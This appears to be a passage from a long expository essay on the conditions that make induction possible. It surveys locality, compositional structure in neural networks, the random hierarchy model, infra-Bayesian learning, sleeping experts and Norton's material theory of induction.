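The physicist Daniel Roberts thinks this kind of reduction makes physics learnable. In *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021), he starts with a theory in which any combination of particles may interact, then restricts it in stages. Applying the same restrictions to the 100 variables, stage by stage, gives the following counts.

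| What the law may contain | Numbers to learn |
|---|---|
| Interactions among any of the variables | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| Interactions among at most three at a time | about 167,000 |
| Interactions among three neighbours only | at most 800 |
| The same interaction in every place | 8 |

Roberts argues that without any restriction, a theory has about as many parameters as there are possible experiments, so it is just a table of results and predicts nothing new. The last restriction reflects the fact that experiments generally turn out the same wherever people do them. A physicist who has measured the electron's charge on Earth doesn't have to measure it again on the Moon.

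But a small law doesn't always lead to a small forecasting model. If a variable's next value depends on itself and its two neighbours, its value 50 steps later can depend on the starting values of 101 variables. A learner may need all of them even if it knows the eight-number rule perfectly. The forecasting model for Simon's building stays small because the links between rooms are weak, and locality alone does not guarantee weak links.

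### Large functions from small steps

Many functions are not sums of local terms. For example, to determine whether an odd number of 100 switches are on, no sum of terms that each involve fewer than 100 switches gives the answer. But the answer is easy to compute in small steps. One can check whether each pair contains an odd number of "on" switches, then combine those results in pairs until one remains, using the same four-entry table 99 times.

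The neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio calls functions like this compositionally sparse, because they are built from functions of a few variables each. In 2017, he and his colleagues compared how many units shallow and deep neural networks need to approximate such functions. The units form layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. For a function of eight variables with a limit on how steeply it changes, a shallow network is guaranteed to get within an error of ε if it has about (1/ε)⁸ units. If the function combines its variables in pairs, a deep network with the same structure needs about 7 × (1/ε)². For an error of 0.1, ignoring constant factors, these formulas give 100 million units for the shallow network and 700 for the deep one.

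Also in 2017, Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick argued that physics explains why real problems have this sort of structure. They pointed to locality, symmetry, and the energy functions in fundamental physics, which are usually polynomials of degree four or less. Such a polynomial in 100 variables has at most about 4.6 million coefficients. They also argued that much data comes from a sequence of simple steps. For instance, a few cosmological numbers determine the statistics of ripples in the early universe, the ripples lead to a pattern of radiation in the sky, and a telescope maps that pattern. They proved that a network with a single hidden layer needs 2^*n* units to multiply *n* numbers. For 20 numbers that is about a million units, while a deep network that multiplies them in pairs needs about 80.

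These results concern the size of network that can represent a function. They do not show that a learner could find the right network from a reasonable number of examples.

### The random hierarchy model

To study that question, *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduces an artificial language called the random hierarchy model. The version with pairs generates data as follows.

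1. Pick a label, which plays the role of a category such as "cat".
2. Replace the label with a pair of high-level symbols, chosen at random from the *m* pairs that the rules allow for it.
3. Replace each of those symbols with one of its own *m* pairs, and continue until there have been *L* rounds of replacement.
4. Give the learner the final string and the label, but none of the symbols in between.

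The researchers pick the rules at random and then keep them fixed. No pair can come from more than one symbol. Pairs that come from the same symbol are "synonyms", because replacing one with another never changes the label.

With eight labels, eight symbols at each level, eight pairs per symbol (*m*) and three rounds (*L*), each string has eight symbols and there are about 16.8 million possible strings. Deep networks learned to label new strings after seeing about *m*^*L* examples per label, or 8 × 8³ = 4,096 in total here. In a two-round version, two-layer networks needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible strings.

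Deep networks can manage with so few examples because local statistics reveal the synonyms. The argument is approximate, but it gives the right number.

1. For any label, 8³ = 512 sequences of choices determine the pair in a given position. There are 64 possible pairs, so each pair gets about eight sequences on average.
2. Because the rules are random, the actual number varies by about √8, or 35% of the average. Each pair is therefore evidence for some labels and against others. Synonyms are evidence for the same labels to exactly the same degree.
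3. There are 8 × 64 = 512 combinations of a label and a pair. In 4,096 examples, each combination turns up about eight times in a given position, so chance alone also makes the counts vary by about 35%.
4. With many fewer examples, chance hides the differences between pairs. With more, the learner can tell which pairs are synonyms.

A learner that recognises synonyms can replace the eight symbols with four higher-level ones, then two, then the label. To check whether networks do something similar, Cagnetta and colleagues swapped synonyms in the input. The swaps stopped affecting the networks' deeper layers once the networks had about as much training data as they needed to label new strings.

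Another of Simon's examples shows why these local statistics matter. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar would have to try about 5 × 10¹⁹ combinations on average. If a faulty dial clicks whenever it reaches its correct setting, the burglar can set each dial separately and needs only about 500 tries. The correlations between pairs and labels are like the clicks. When Cagnetta and colleagues chose rules without such correlations, deep networks with the right structure did hardly better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings. The simplest problem without these correlations is deciding whether an odd number of switches are on.

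In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) have since proved that a deep network trained one layer at a time can learn the model from roughly *m*^*L* examples. The number of symbols to group together is built into their network, and their proof requires the final label to be correlated with the low-level parts. They don't prove that shallow networks need exponentially more data, a claim that still depends on experiments and informal arguments.

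A hierarchical source doesn't guarantee such correlations. *Phase structure of the Random Language Model* (2026) examines random grammars whose output ranges from near gibberish to structured text, depending on a parameter called temperature. All these grammars are hierarchical, but correlations between visible symbols emerge only over part of the range.

### Tests on text and images

The random hierarchy model is much more regular than real data. Its trees all have the same shape, and as *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) points out, its strings are all equally likely, whereas some real sentences are much more common than others.

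Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, tested a related idea on text. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance *n* between them, roughly as *n*^(−β). The uncertainty about the next token falls towards a minimum as the model sees more of the preceding text, with the remaining excess shrinking roughly as *n*^(−γ). A model trained on *P* tokens can detect only correlations that are larger than the sampling noise, which is proportional to 1/√*P*. It can therefore use text up to a distance that grows as *P*^(1/(2β)). If it quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its avoidable error should shrink as

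*P*^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, β is about 0.88 and γ about 0.325. The predicted exponent is 0.185, so ten times as much text should reduce the avoidable error by about a third. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141, so the same increase should reduce it by a little over a quarter. The measured learning curves were consistent with both predictions over most of the range tested.

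This is good evidence that language models can learn from nearby words first and then gradually from more distant ones. It is weaker evidence for hierarchy, because the formula depends only on the two measured exponents, and hierarchy is just one possible explanation for them. The test also covered distances of only a few tens of tokens.

*What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) tested hierarchy more directly, with language models that can combine tokens only with their neighbours, in a tree. On TinyStories, these models predicted the next token about as well as the best available models when they saw up to about eight tokens. With longer contexts they did worse than deep transformers, the networks behind most current language models, in which any token can directly influence any later one. Das and colleagues say the gap may come from poor training methods. If it doesn't,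 a tree of neighbouring tokens misses something important about language beyond the length of a short sentence.

Other tests use diffusion models, which learn to generate data by removing noise. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) reports that models trained on more text write passages with longer-range correlations, and that image models learn in stages. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes experiments that partly scramble an image or a text with noise, then restore it with a diffusion model. A hierarchical model of the data predicts that, at a certain level of noise, large, connected regions will change because a high-level feature has changed. The experiments found this in both images and text. These results fit the hierarchical view well, although they don't rule out other kinds of long-range structure.

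### Makers and observers

Evidence from text is also limited because people write for readers like themselves. Simon notes that books consist of chapters, sections, paragraphs and sentences, and that people asked to draw a face usually start with the outline, then add the eyes and mouth, then the pupils and lashes. If writers plan in parts because their memories are limited, the hierarchy in their texts reflects those limits. This hierarchy helps anyone learning to predict text, but it is little evidence about the structure of rivers or ecosystems. Images are somewhat better evidence because nobody designed the structure of most animals and landscapes, though people choose what to photograph.

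Simon also wondered whether the world only looks hierarchical because people fail to notice or understand the parts that aren't. Because of the watchmaker argument, he thought that real hierarchy was "at least half the truth".

Roberts raises a similar doubt about locality. People and their instruments occupy small regions, so the experiments they can do mostly measure local correlations. Comparing a large fraction of a system's particles across vast distances would be practically impossible, and the results would look like noise to us. So it is unsurprising that our theories predict the results of local experiments. Roberts adds that local measurements often can't distinguish a truly random state from one that developed under simple local laws.

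This is a reason not to conclude that everything about the world is simple, but being small doesn't make an observer's surroundings predictable. If the temperature in one cubicle depended equally on every cubicle in the city, someone with a single thermometer would see changes they could neither explain nor predict. Roberts says that without locality, any disturbance would immediately affect everything, leaving experimenters with nothing useful to track. Local experiments therefore succeed partly because of how the world is. He also suggests, more speculatively, that observers who can do experiments might not exist without locality. Even if that is true, they could still encounter many systems whose parts are too tightly connected to study separately.

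### Local rules with hidden steps

A perfectly local system can still be impossible for a bounded learner to predict. A computer chip consists of logic gates that mostly have only a few inputs, yet it can run a pseudorandom generator. Cryptographers have proposed generators, based on an idea of Oded Goldreich's, in which each output bit depends on just five bits of the key. The security of these generators, like that of others, is a conjecture.

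In 2024, Poggio and the mathematician Maia Fraser argued that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is compositionally sparse. If they are right, the functions that pseudorandom generators compute are compositionally sparse too, so compositional sparsity cannot be the regularity that separates learnable functions from unlearnable ones.

A better way to separate them is by what the learner can observe. Ren and colleagues point out that the random hierarchy model would be easy to learn if the intermediate symbols were visible, because the learner could read off the rules. Similarly, someone who could watch every wire on the chip would soon learn what each gate did, and could also read the key. Someone who sees only the output gets no sign of partial progress to guide the search.

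Most learners see only some of the steps that lead to what they observe. Locality helps them when they can observe neighbouring parts directly, as physicists often can in a laboratory. Elsewhere, they also need either weak links between groups of parts, so that a few averages are enough, or correlations that reveal the hidden parts through their effects.

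## Partial descriptions: learning some features and leaving the rest open

People often predict one thing well while knowing almost nothing about what surrounds it. A commuter can rely on the first train of the day without knowing who will be on it. So induction may work even if the world as a whole is too complicated to predict, as long as some useful features of it are easy to predict. To use such a feature, a learner needs partial descriptions, which are hypotheses that constrain some features of the world and leave the others open. In standard Bayesian learning, by contrast, each hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations.

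### Laplace's rule on blocks that double in length

Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, shows what can happen when all of a learner's complete hypotheses are false. Her learner predicts a sequence of bits using Laplace's rule, which gives the next bit a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 2) of being 1 when *n* of the first *N* bits were 1s. The rule assumes that the bits are independent tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. If the bits alternate between 0 and 1, the learner misses the pattern and its probability settles near one half, though no coin hypothesis does better.

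Now suppose the bits come in blocks that double in length: one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, and so on.

1. After eleven blocks there are 2,047 bits, and 1,365 of them are 1s.
2. Laplace's rule gives another 1 a probability of 1,366/2,049, which is two thirds.
3. The next 2,048 bits are all 0s. The rule favours 1 for the first 683 of them.
4. By the end of that block, the rule gives about two thirds to 0, just before 4,096 1s in a row.

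The same thing happens at the end of every later block, so more data never help. But two modest claims about this sequence are true and easy to discover. The share of 1s so far keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds, and each bit is nearly always the same as the one before. Someone who always guessed a repeat would make only ten mistakes from the second bit through the 2,047th. Neither claim assigns a probability to every sequence, so neither can be on a standard Bayesian learner's list.

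A learner with a longer list would include the doubling blocks and soon predict them perfectly. But a bounded learner's list always has gaps.

### The big world hypothesis

In 2024, the computer scientists Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton gave the name "big world hypothesis" to the claim that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts this with the view that some underlying function produces reality and that ever larger models will approximate that function. If the big world hypothesis is right, learners will always need partial descriptions, which on the other view are a temporary measure.

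*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the hypothesis by placing the agent inside its environment. The environment has unlimited space, can carry out any computation, and follows the same local rule everywhere. The agent is a machine that occupies a finite region of it. The region's size limits the agent's memory, so however large the agent is, there are patterns of behaviour it can't produce.

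They also prove that agents that seek "interactivity" should never stop learning. Interactivity is the complexity of an agent's future behaviour minus the complexity of that behaviour given its past. Behaviour scores highly if it is complicated in itself but predictable from experience, and an agent that stops learning can't keep its score high. But the result depends on that unusual goal. An agent that only wanted to catch the first train could learn the timetable and then stop learning.

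A fixed world can also seem to change to a learner with little memory. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) calls an environment non-stationary for an agent if new observations keep providing information about the future that the agent's memory lacks. This can happen even if the complete history contains that information. For example, suppose a world repeats the same million random bits forever. A learner with unlimited memory has stored the whole sequence after one cycle, but a learner with room for about a thousand bits keeps seeing bits it has forgotten.

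The small learner can memorise a thousand of the bits, predict those every time they recur, and guess the rest. It will then be right about 50.05% of the time. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) finds similarly that decision-makers whose memory grows no faster than the number of possible states of the world effectively ignore almost all of those states, whatever rule they use to update their memory. Small learners therefore have to leave things out, and what they keep may be of little use.

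### Infra-Bayesianism

The AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for learners whose hypotheses don't include the true world. It builds on an older field, imprecise probability. Each hypothesis is a credal set, meaning a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means any weighted average of two members is also a member, and "closed" means the set includes its boundary. For a single coin toss, a credal set could contain every distribution that gives heads a probability from 0.3 to 0.45.

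The learner evaluates each plan by its expected payoff under the member of the credal set least favourable to that plan, and chooses the plan with the highest result. It does not assign probabilities to the members of the set. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished risks that people can put a number on from uncertainties that they can't.

On the podcast AXRP, Kosoy illustrates the idea with an endless sequence of bits. Suppose the hypothesis is that every odd-numbered bit is 0. Its credal set contains every distribution that gives this claim probability 1, whatever it implies about the even-numbered bits. Those bits could follow a pattern, come from coin flips, or be impossible for any computer to generate.

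A learner who accepts this hypothesis values bets as follows.

- A ticket that pays $1 if bit 7 is 0 is worth $1.
- A ticket that pays $1 if bit 8 is 0 is worth nothing, because in the worst case bit 8 is 1.
- A ticket that pays $1 if bit 8 is 1 is also worth nothing.
- The two tickets on bit 8 are worth $1 as a pair, since one of them must pay.

No single probability distribution leads to these values. A Bayesian who gives bit 8 a probability *p* of being 0 values the separate tickets at *p* and 1 − *p* dollars, so at least one of them is worth 50 cents or more.

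A learner usually has several hypotheses, and it can assign ordinary weights to those. If hypothesis *i* has weight *wᵢ* and credal set *Cᵢ*, the value of a plan π is

*V*(π) = Σ *wᵢ* × min { E[payoff | μ, π] : μ in *Cᵢ* }

Suppose a learner can bet $1 at even odds on any of 200 bits. It gives 2% weight to the hypothesis that all the odd-numbered bits are 0, and 98% to the hypothesis that anything can happen. One plan is to bet on 0 at each odd-numbered bit and stop for good after the first loss. Under the first hypothesis, this plan wins $100. Under the second, the worst outcome is losing $1 on the first bet. The plan's value is 0.02 × 100 − 0.98 × 1, or $1.02, which is better than never betting. So if the odd-numbered bits really are 0, the learner bets on all of them and wins every time. It doesn't bet on the even-numbered bits, because neither hypothesis guarantees any gain from them.

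### Why not take an average?

An obvious alternative, averaging over all the distributions in the credal set, produces a single distribution that gives a definite probability to bit 8 and every other even-numbered bit. If the average treats those bits as fair coin tosses, for example, it gives a probability of about 95% that between about 470 and 530 of the next thousand will be 1s, even though nothing in the hypothesis supports this prediction.

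These unsupported predictions can also make a learner abandon the part it got right. Suppose a Bayesian learner gives two hypotheses equal weight. Hypothesis *A* is that the odd-numbered bits are always 0 and each even-numbered bit is 1 with probability 0.1. Hypothesis *B* is that every bit is a fair coin toss. In fact, the odd-numbered bits are all 0 and the even-numbered bits are all 1.

1. Each pair of bits is 0 followed by 1. *A* gives this a probability of 1 × 0.1 = 0.1.
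2. *B* gives it a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
3. Each pair therefore multiplies the odds in favour of *B* by 2.5. After ten pairs they are about 9,500 to 1.

The learner ends up almost certain that the odd-numbered bits are coin tosses, even though *A* has predicted all of them perfectly. The learner has rejected a true regularity because of a bad guess about something else.

Gelb gives another example, in which an opponent controls the open part. Omega, a powerful predictor, will ask one of two yes-or-no questions. The two answers are independent, and each is equally likely to be yes or no. A correct answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks he has an even chance whichever question he gets, so he expects to gain 5 cents a round. But Omega can predict his answers and choose a question he will get wrong. Bob would get both questions right only a quarter of the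 time, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that includes every way Omega might choose. Whatever she answers, she would expect a loss under some member of the set, so she declines to bet.

A Bayesian who suspected Omega would also decline, but he would have to think of the possibility that the choice of question depends on his answers and give it enough weight, while Ingrid only has to leave open whether it does.

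### Changing one's mind consistently

Worst-case reasoning can make a learner reverse its plans for no good reason. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A learner can choose between a ticket that pays $1 if the next ball is red or yellow and one that pays $1 if it is black or yellow. In the worst case the first ticket wins a third of the time, while the second always wins two thirds of the time, so the learner takes the second.

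Someone then draws a ball and announces that it isn't yellow. If the learner applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in its credal set, the worst-case probability is one third for red and zero for black, so the learner now prefers the other ticket. But both tickets would have paid on yellow, so learning that the ball isn't yellow shouldn't change the learner's preference.

Kosoy says that she and Appel needed objects more general than credal sets because of this kind of inconsistency. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the solution. After an observation, the learner keeps track of how probable each distribution made that observation, and of the payoff it would have expected if something else had happened. In the urn example, the black-or-yellow ticket is still worth two thirds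 whatever the proportions, and the other ticket is still worth one third in the worst case, so the learner keeps its ticket.

### Forecasters that may abstain

If we only want to predict, a simpler way to use partial descriptions is to combine forecasters that each make predictions only on some occasions, which computer scientists call sleeping experts. Yoav Freund, Robert Schapire and colleagues studied how to do this in 1997. One expert could predict rain when the barometer is falling, and another could predict 0 for every odd-numbered bit, with both abstaining otherwise.

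The earlier guarantee for Bayesian learners extends to sleeping experts by a neat trick.

1. Whenever an expert abstains, pretend that its forecast is the same as the learner's own.
2. The learner's forecast is then just the weighted average of the experts that are awake.
3. Each expert now has a forecast for every occasion, so the earlier bound applies. The learner's total score is worse than that of an expert with starting weight *w* by at most log₂(1/*w*) bits.
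4. The two forecasts are identical whenever the expert abstains, so the whole difference comes from the occasions on which it was awake.

If the odd-bit expert starts with a weight of one in a thousand and is always right, the learner will guess fewer than ten odd-numbered bits wrongly, however long the sequence is. Whatever the even-numbered bits are, they don't reduce the expert's weight, so the mistake in the example with *A* and *B* can't happen. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz's defence of induction, called meta-induction, also relies on guarantees of this general kind.

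Solomonoff's learner can do something similar, even though it has only complete hypotheses. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) consider sequences in which each even-numbered bit copies the bit before it and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. The whole sequence may be uncomputable, so Solomonoff's original theorem doesn't apply. They prove that the learner's probability for the correct even-numbered bit still approaches 1. More generally, the learner learns any computable rule that applies infinitely often and is always right when it applies.

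This works only if the learner's probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to one. In Solomonoff's basic formula they add up to less, because some programs stop or get stuck without printing another bit. Lattimore and colleagues show that the learner can fail on the copying pattern if its probabilities aren't corrected to add up to one. Their theorem gives no limit on the number of mistakes, and it covers only rules without exceptions.

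The result weakens the claim that a learner using complete hypotheses can't learn from data that is only partly regular. But Solomonoff's learner is uncomputable and considers every computable hypothesis, including countless ways of filling in the arbitrary bits. A bounded learner can consider only a few, and the example with *A* and *B* shows what can go wrong when none of them is any good.

In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, Kosoy (2017) proves a more general result for hypotheses that are convex sets of distributions. She associates each hypothesis with gamblers whose bets are sure to be profitable if it is true. We can think of the forecaster's probabilities as the prices of these bets. Suppose every odd-numbered bit is 0. If a ticket paying $1 for a 0 at each of these bits always cost 90 cents, a gambler who reinvested everything would multiply their money about 38,000 times in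 a hundred bets, at the forecaster's expense. The forecaster avoids such losses by moving its probabilities towards those that the true hypothesis allows. It still produces a probability for every bit, but the theorem doesn't imply that its probabilities are any good for the bits that the hypothesis leaves unconstrained.

A learner may have to choose between actions as well as make predictions. In a theory called bounded inductive rationality, an agent faces a long series of decision problems, and each hypothesis recommends actions and predicts the reward for taking them. The agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often, and follow those whose advice earns the high rewards they predict. It doesn't need a model of the whole world, or even the ability to work out everything that follows from what it knows.

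Such an agent learns to value a lottery at its average payout, even if the draws are only pseudorandom, just as the learner that saw pseudorandom bits in groups of three could learn how often 1s appeared. But endless testing is safe only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. An agent that eats a mushroom to test whether it is edible could die.

### Pessimism about everything left open

The worst-case rule protects Ingrid from Omega, but if Omega chose its questions at random, she would still decline to bet and would miss a gain of 5 cents a round. Most of what a learner leaves open is more like a random choice than a hostile one. The weather, for example, doesn't change in response to someone's plans for a picnic.

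This pessimism can also make the theory's guarantees too weak. The guarantees are about regret, the difference between the learner's loss and the smallest loss it could have ensured. In infra-Bayesianism, each loss is the worst case under a given hypothesis.

Suppose a learner knows that it loses 1 unit whenever it touches a hot stove, and leaves everything else open. Other events can make it lose anywhere from 0 to 10 units a day. The best plan is never to touch the stove, which ensures a loss of at most 10 a day. But if the learner instead touches the stove once on each day when nothing else goes wrong, it loses 1 on those days and at most 10 on the others. Its worst-case loss is still 10 a day, so its regret is zero. A theorem that only guarantees low regret therefore doesn't rule out this plan.

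One could add hypotheses that limit how bad everything else can be. If other events cause an average loss of at most 2 units a day, touching the stove on good days does increase the worst-case loss. But these hypotheses must specify a period to average over. A limit on the average over any fixed period, such as a hundred days, fails if good and bad spells keep getting longer, like the doubling blocks. A limit on the average over the learner's whole life doesn't help either, because the learner might need much of its life to test it.

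Defenders of infra-Bayesianism can reply that a sensible algorithm wouldn't touch the stove unless some still-plausible hypothesis implied a benefit. This is probably true of many algorithms, but the theory aimed to prove that learners behave well, and low regret alone doesn't prove this.

Still, infra-Bayesian guarantees can cover worlds that ordinary guarantees don't. For example, suppose a sequence has a 0 at every position divisible by a square number larger than 1, and a 1 everywhere else. No deterministic machine with finitely many states can generate this sequence, because the machine's output would eventually repeat and the sequence never does. But a learner that can count to 36 can represent the partial rule that positions divisible by 4 or 9 contain 0s. This rule covers a third of all positions and about 85% of the 0s. If the learner's hypotheses include the rule, the infra-Bayesian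 guarantee rules out some serious mistakes that an ordinary guarantee for finite-state models would allow.

### Experiments with slot machines

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learner of its kind and tested it on small gambling problems. In one, the learner repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile process sets both probabilities each time. The learner always plays the second machine, which ensures an average payout of at least 0.4.

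The infra-Bayesian learner had a lower worst-case regret than the Bayesian learners in the experiment, but those learners started out certain of particular probabilities at the extremes of the allowed ranges. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian who treated all the allowed probabilities as equally likely would also choose the second machine. The experiment shows that a Bayesian's choice can depend on its prior, but not that a reasonable prior leads to a worse choice. The infra-Bayesian learner would stay with the second machine even if the first kept paying more. This is sensible if the process is hostile, but in other cases it means ignoring useful evidence.

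A second experiment allowed some learning. One machine pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the learner doesn't know which is which. The world is either "safe" or "risky", and in a risky world the better-paying machine also has a small chance of costing the learner 1,000 units. The infra-Bayesian learner did not assign a probability to whether the world was risky, while the Bayesian learners started with either an accurate probability or a badly wrong one.

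| Share of worlds that are risky | Learner | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian learner did as well as a well-informed Bayesian and far better than a misinformed one. When most worlds were safe, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian's. In a safe world, each play of the worse machine loses 0.4 units on average, so a regret of 39.6 equals 99 such plays. If we treat these medians as rough averages, the infra-Bayesian learner has lower regret than the Bayesian that assigns a 1% probability to risky worlds when more than about 6% of worlds are risky.

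The results reasonably demonstrate what the worst-case rule gains and loses. They don't show that it works in a big world, because the problems have only a few possible outcomes and the researchers supplied all the hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues also note that their bounds on regret still grow in proportion to the number of plays.

### What the world still has to provide

Partial descriptions remove the need for the whole world to be simple, or even computable. Infra-Bayesian learning still needs the true world to belong to at least one of the learner's credal sets, which is a weaker form of realizability. This condition is easy to satisfy, since the set of all distributions contains every possible world, but that set supports no predictions. Smaller sets are more useful but more likely to exclude the true world. A partial description therefore helps only if the world has some property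 that is specific enough to be useful and easy enough for the learner to find and check.

Some worlds, such as a stream of single pseudorandom bits, have no learnable partial description. The prospects are better for some real systems. In *Prediction in Projection*, Garland and Bradley (2015) forecast complicated systems from a record of a single changing quantity. The standard method combines the quantity's latest value with enough earlier values to reconstruct the system's full state, then finds similar moments in the past and looks at what happened next. Garland and Bradley used only two values, which is often too few for a correct reconstruction, but in many cases their forecasts were more accurate than those from the full reconstruction.

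One likely reason is that close matches are easier to find when there are fewer numbers to match. With 10,000 past moments spread evenly over the possibilities, the nearest match is typically within about 1% of the full range if there are two numbers, but only within about 30% if there are eight. So a learner with limited data can do better with a partial description than a fuller one, as long as the omitted details don't matter much.

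The property also has to persist. "Every odd-numbered bit is 0" and "every odd-numbered bit is 0 until the millionth bit, and 1 after that" are both partial descriptions, and they fit the first 999,999 bits equally well, so the grue problem arises again. The learner's weights have to favour the description that will stay true, and leaving the even-numbered bits open doesn't help with that.

Finally, the property has to affect something the learner cares about. If all the learner's payoffs depend on the even-numbered bits and its only hypothesis is about the odd-numbered ones, it can predict half the sequence perfectly and still have no way to choose a bet. Animals and people may partly avoid this problem, because they can often change what they rely on. A farmer who can't predict the rain can dig a well, and then only needs to know that the well will have water.

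## The view that no general assumption is needed

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for one regularity assumption behind all induction. Some of them replace the single assumption with many local facts. A farmer who digs a well, for example, relies on a fact about groundwater and doesn't need a theory about the structure of the world. Other philosophers compare methods of prediction and try to assume nothing about the world.

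### Bismuth and wax

Suppose a chemist melts a few samples of the element bismuth at 271 °C and concludes that all bismuth melts at that temperature. Chemistry textbooks print such figures based on a few measurements. But if a few samples of wax melt at 91 °C, it would be rash to conclude that all wax does. Both inferences have the form "some A's are B, so all A's are B", so their form can't be what makes the first one good. John Stuart Mill thought that anyone who could explain such differences would have solved the problem of induction.

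Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, uses chemistry to explain why we can generalize about physical properties from some samples of an element but not from some samples of wax. Samples of the same element generally have the same physical properties, and this fact licenses the first inference. No similar fact licenses the second, because "wax" is a name for many different mixtures of hydrocarbons. Norton's slogan is "All induction is local", by which he means that every good induction depends on facts about its own subject and that no rule of induction works everywhere.

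The fact about elements holds only generally. Some elements, such as sulphur, come in several forms with different melting points, so the chemist takes the risk that bismuth does too. If the fact had no exceptions, her conclusion would follow by deduction.

Norton argues that any general principle of induction is either too vague to use or too specific to be general. We could restrict the rule to "uniform" classes, but without particular facts about substances such as bismuth or wax, we can only define a uniform class as one for which the rule works. Russell's postulate of continuity is definite, but it would make induction impossible in any universe where things act on one another at a distance. McCaskey (2020), in *Reviving Material Theories of Induction*, agrees that formal rules have caused persistent trouble, but finds accounts of induction that do without them as far back as Aristotle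 and Cicero.

The fact about elements is what a bounded learner needs. There are only about a hundred elements, so a few hundred measurements can give the melting point of nearly every sample of an element that anyone will ever handle. This is Keynes's limited variety, confined to chemistry. According to Norton, an element is uniform because its samples consist of the same kind of atom, arranged in the same way. His theory therefore still requires structure, though he denies that all successful inductions rely on the same kind.

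### Does every assumption need another?

The philosopher Elliott Sober reached a similar view in *Reconstructing the Past* (1988), a book about how biologists infer evolutionary history. He argued that observations support a hypothesis only relative to a background theory. Astronomers expect the sun to rise tomorrow because of what they know about planetary motion, without needing a principle that nature is uniform. Sober thought that even a preference for simple hypotheses relies on an unstated empirical theory about the subject. If so, simplicity alone is no reason to accept a hypothesis, and a learner that favours short programs implicitly assumes something about its world.

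Sober also thought that Hume's argument contained a logical mistake. Everyone has a mother, but it doesn't follow that one woman is everyone's mother. Similarly, every induction may need some assumption without all of them needing the same one. Hume's charge of circularity depends on all inductions sharing one assumption, because only then must an argument from experience use the assumption it is meant to support.

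Sober still agreed with Hume's sceptical conclusion. If observations support a theory only with the help of another theory, we can ask what supports that one, and we never find observations that are enough by themselves. Huemer, in *There Is No Pure Empirical Reasoning*, similarly argues that reasoning from experience needs background attitudes that neither observation nor logic can justify.

In 2005, Samir Okasha compared Sober's analysis with Norton's and concluded that the general problem remained. Norton had suggested that some chains of justification might end in "brute facts of experience". Okasha pointed out that this contradicts Norton's own theory, because if brute observations could support conclusions about unobserved cases on their own, induction wouldn't need licensing facts. In an earlier paper, Okasha had argued that Hume's argument fails if people don't follow fixed inductive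 rules at all. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton thinks this goes too far, since a rule that fails in some places can still be a good rule in others.

Thomas Kelly sharpened the objection in 2010. He considered someone who knows only what they have observed and is about to make their first induction. According to Norton, they need a general fact to license it. But a general fact goes beyond what they have observed, so they could only have learned it by an earlier induction, and they haven't made one.

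### Towers and arches

Norton (2013) replies in *A material dissolution of the problem of induction* that nobody was ever in this position. Babies already like sweet things and avoid heights, and even the report that a ball is red draws on general knowledge of shapes and colours. More importantly, he thinks Kelly's objection treats science as a tower, in which each claim rests only on claims closer to observation. He compares it instead to a stone arch, in which each stone needs support from the stones above and below it.

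His example is the orbit of Venus.

1. Astronomers have recorded the planet's position on a limited number of nights, and infinitely many curves fit those positions.
2. They choose an ellipse because Newton's law of gravity implies that planets move in ellipses, or very nearly.
3. The orbits in turn support Newton's law. Newton proved that if a planet retraces the same path on every orbit, the force on it must weaken with the square of the distance. If the exponent were 2.01 instead of 2, a nearly circular orbit would swivel by about 1.8 degrees each time round.

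So the law and the orbit support each other. Norton compares hypotheses to the scaffolding that holds up an arch's stones until the last one is in place. He thinks scientists can adopt a law provisionally and use it to interpret their data, as long as they later find proper support for it.

In a mature science, this support comes from many sources. In lectures in the winter of 1862–63, the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz went through falling weights, springs, steam engines, chemical reactions and electric currents, and found that energy was conserved in each case. Norton accepts that some of this support is circular, but argues that circularity does harm only if it leads to a contradiction or leaves the answer undetermined.

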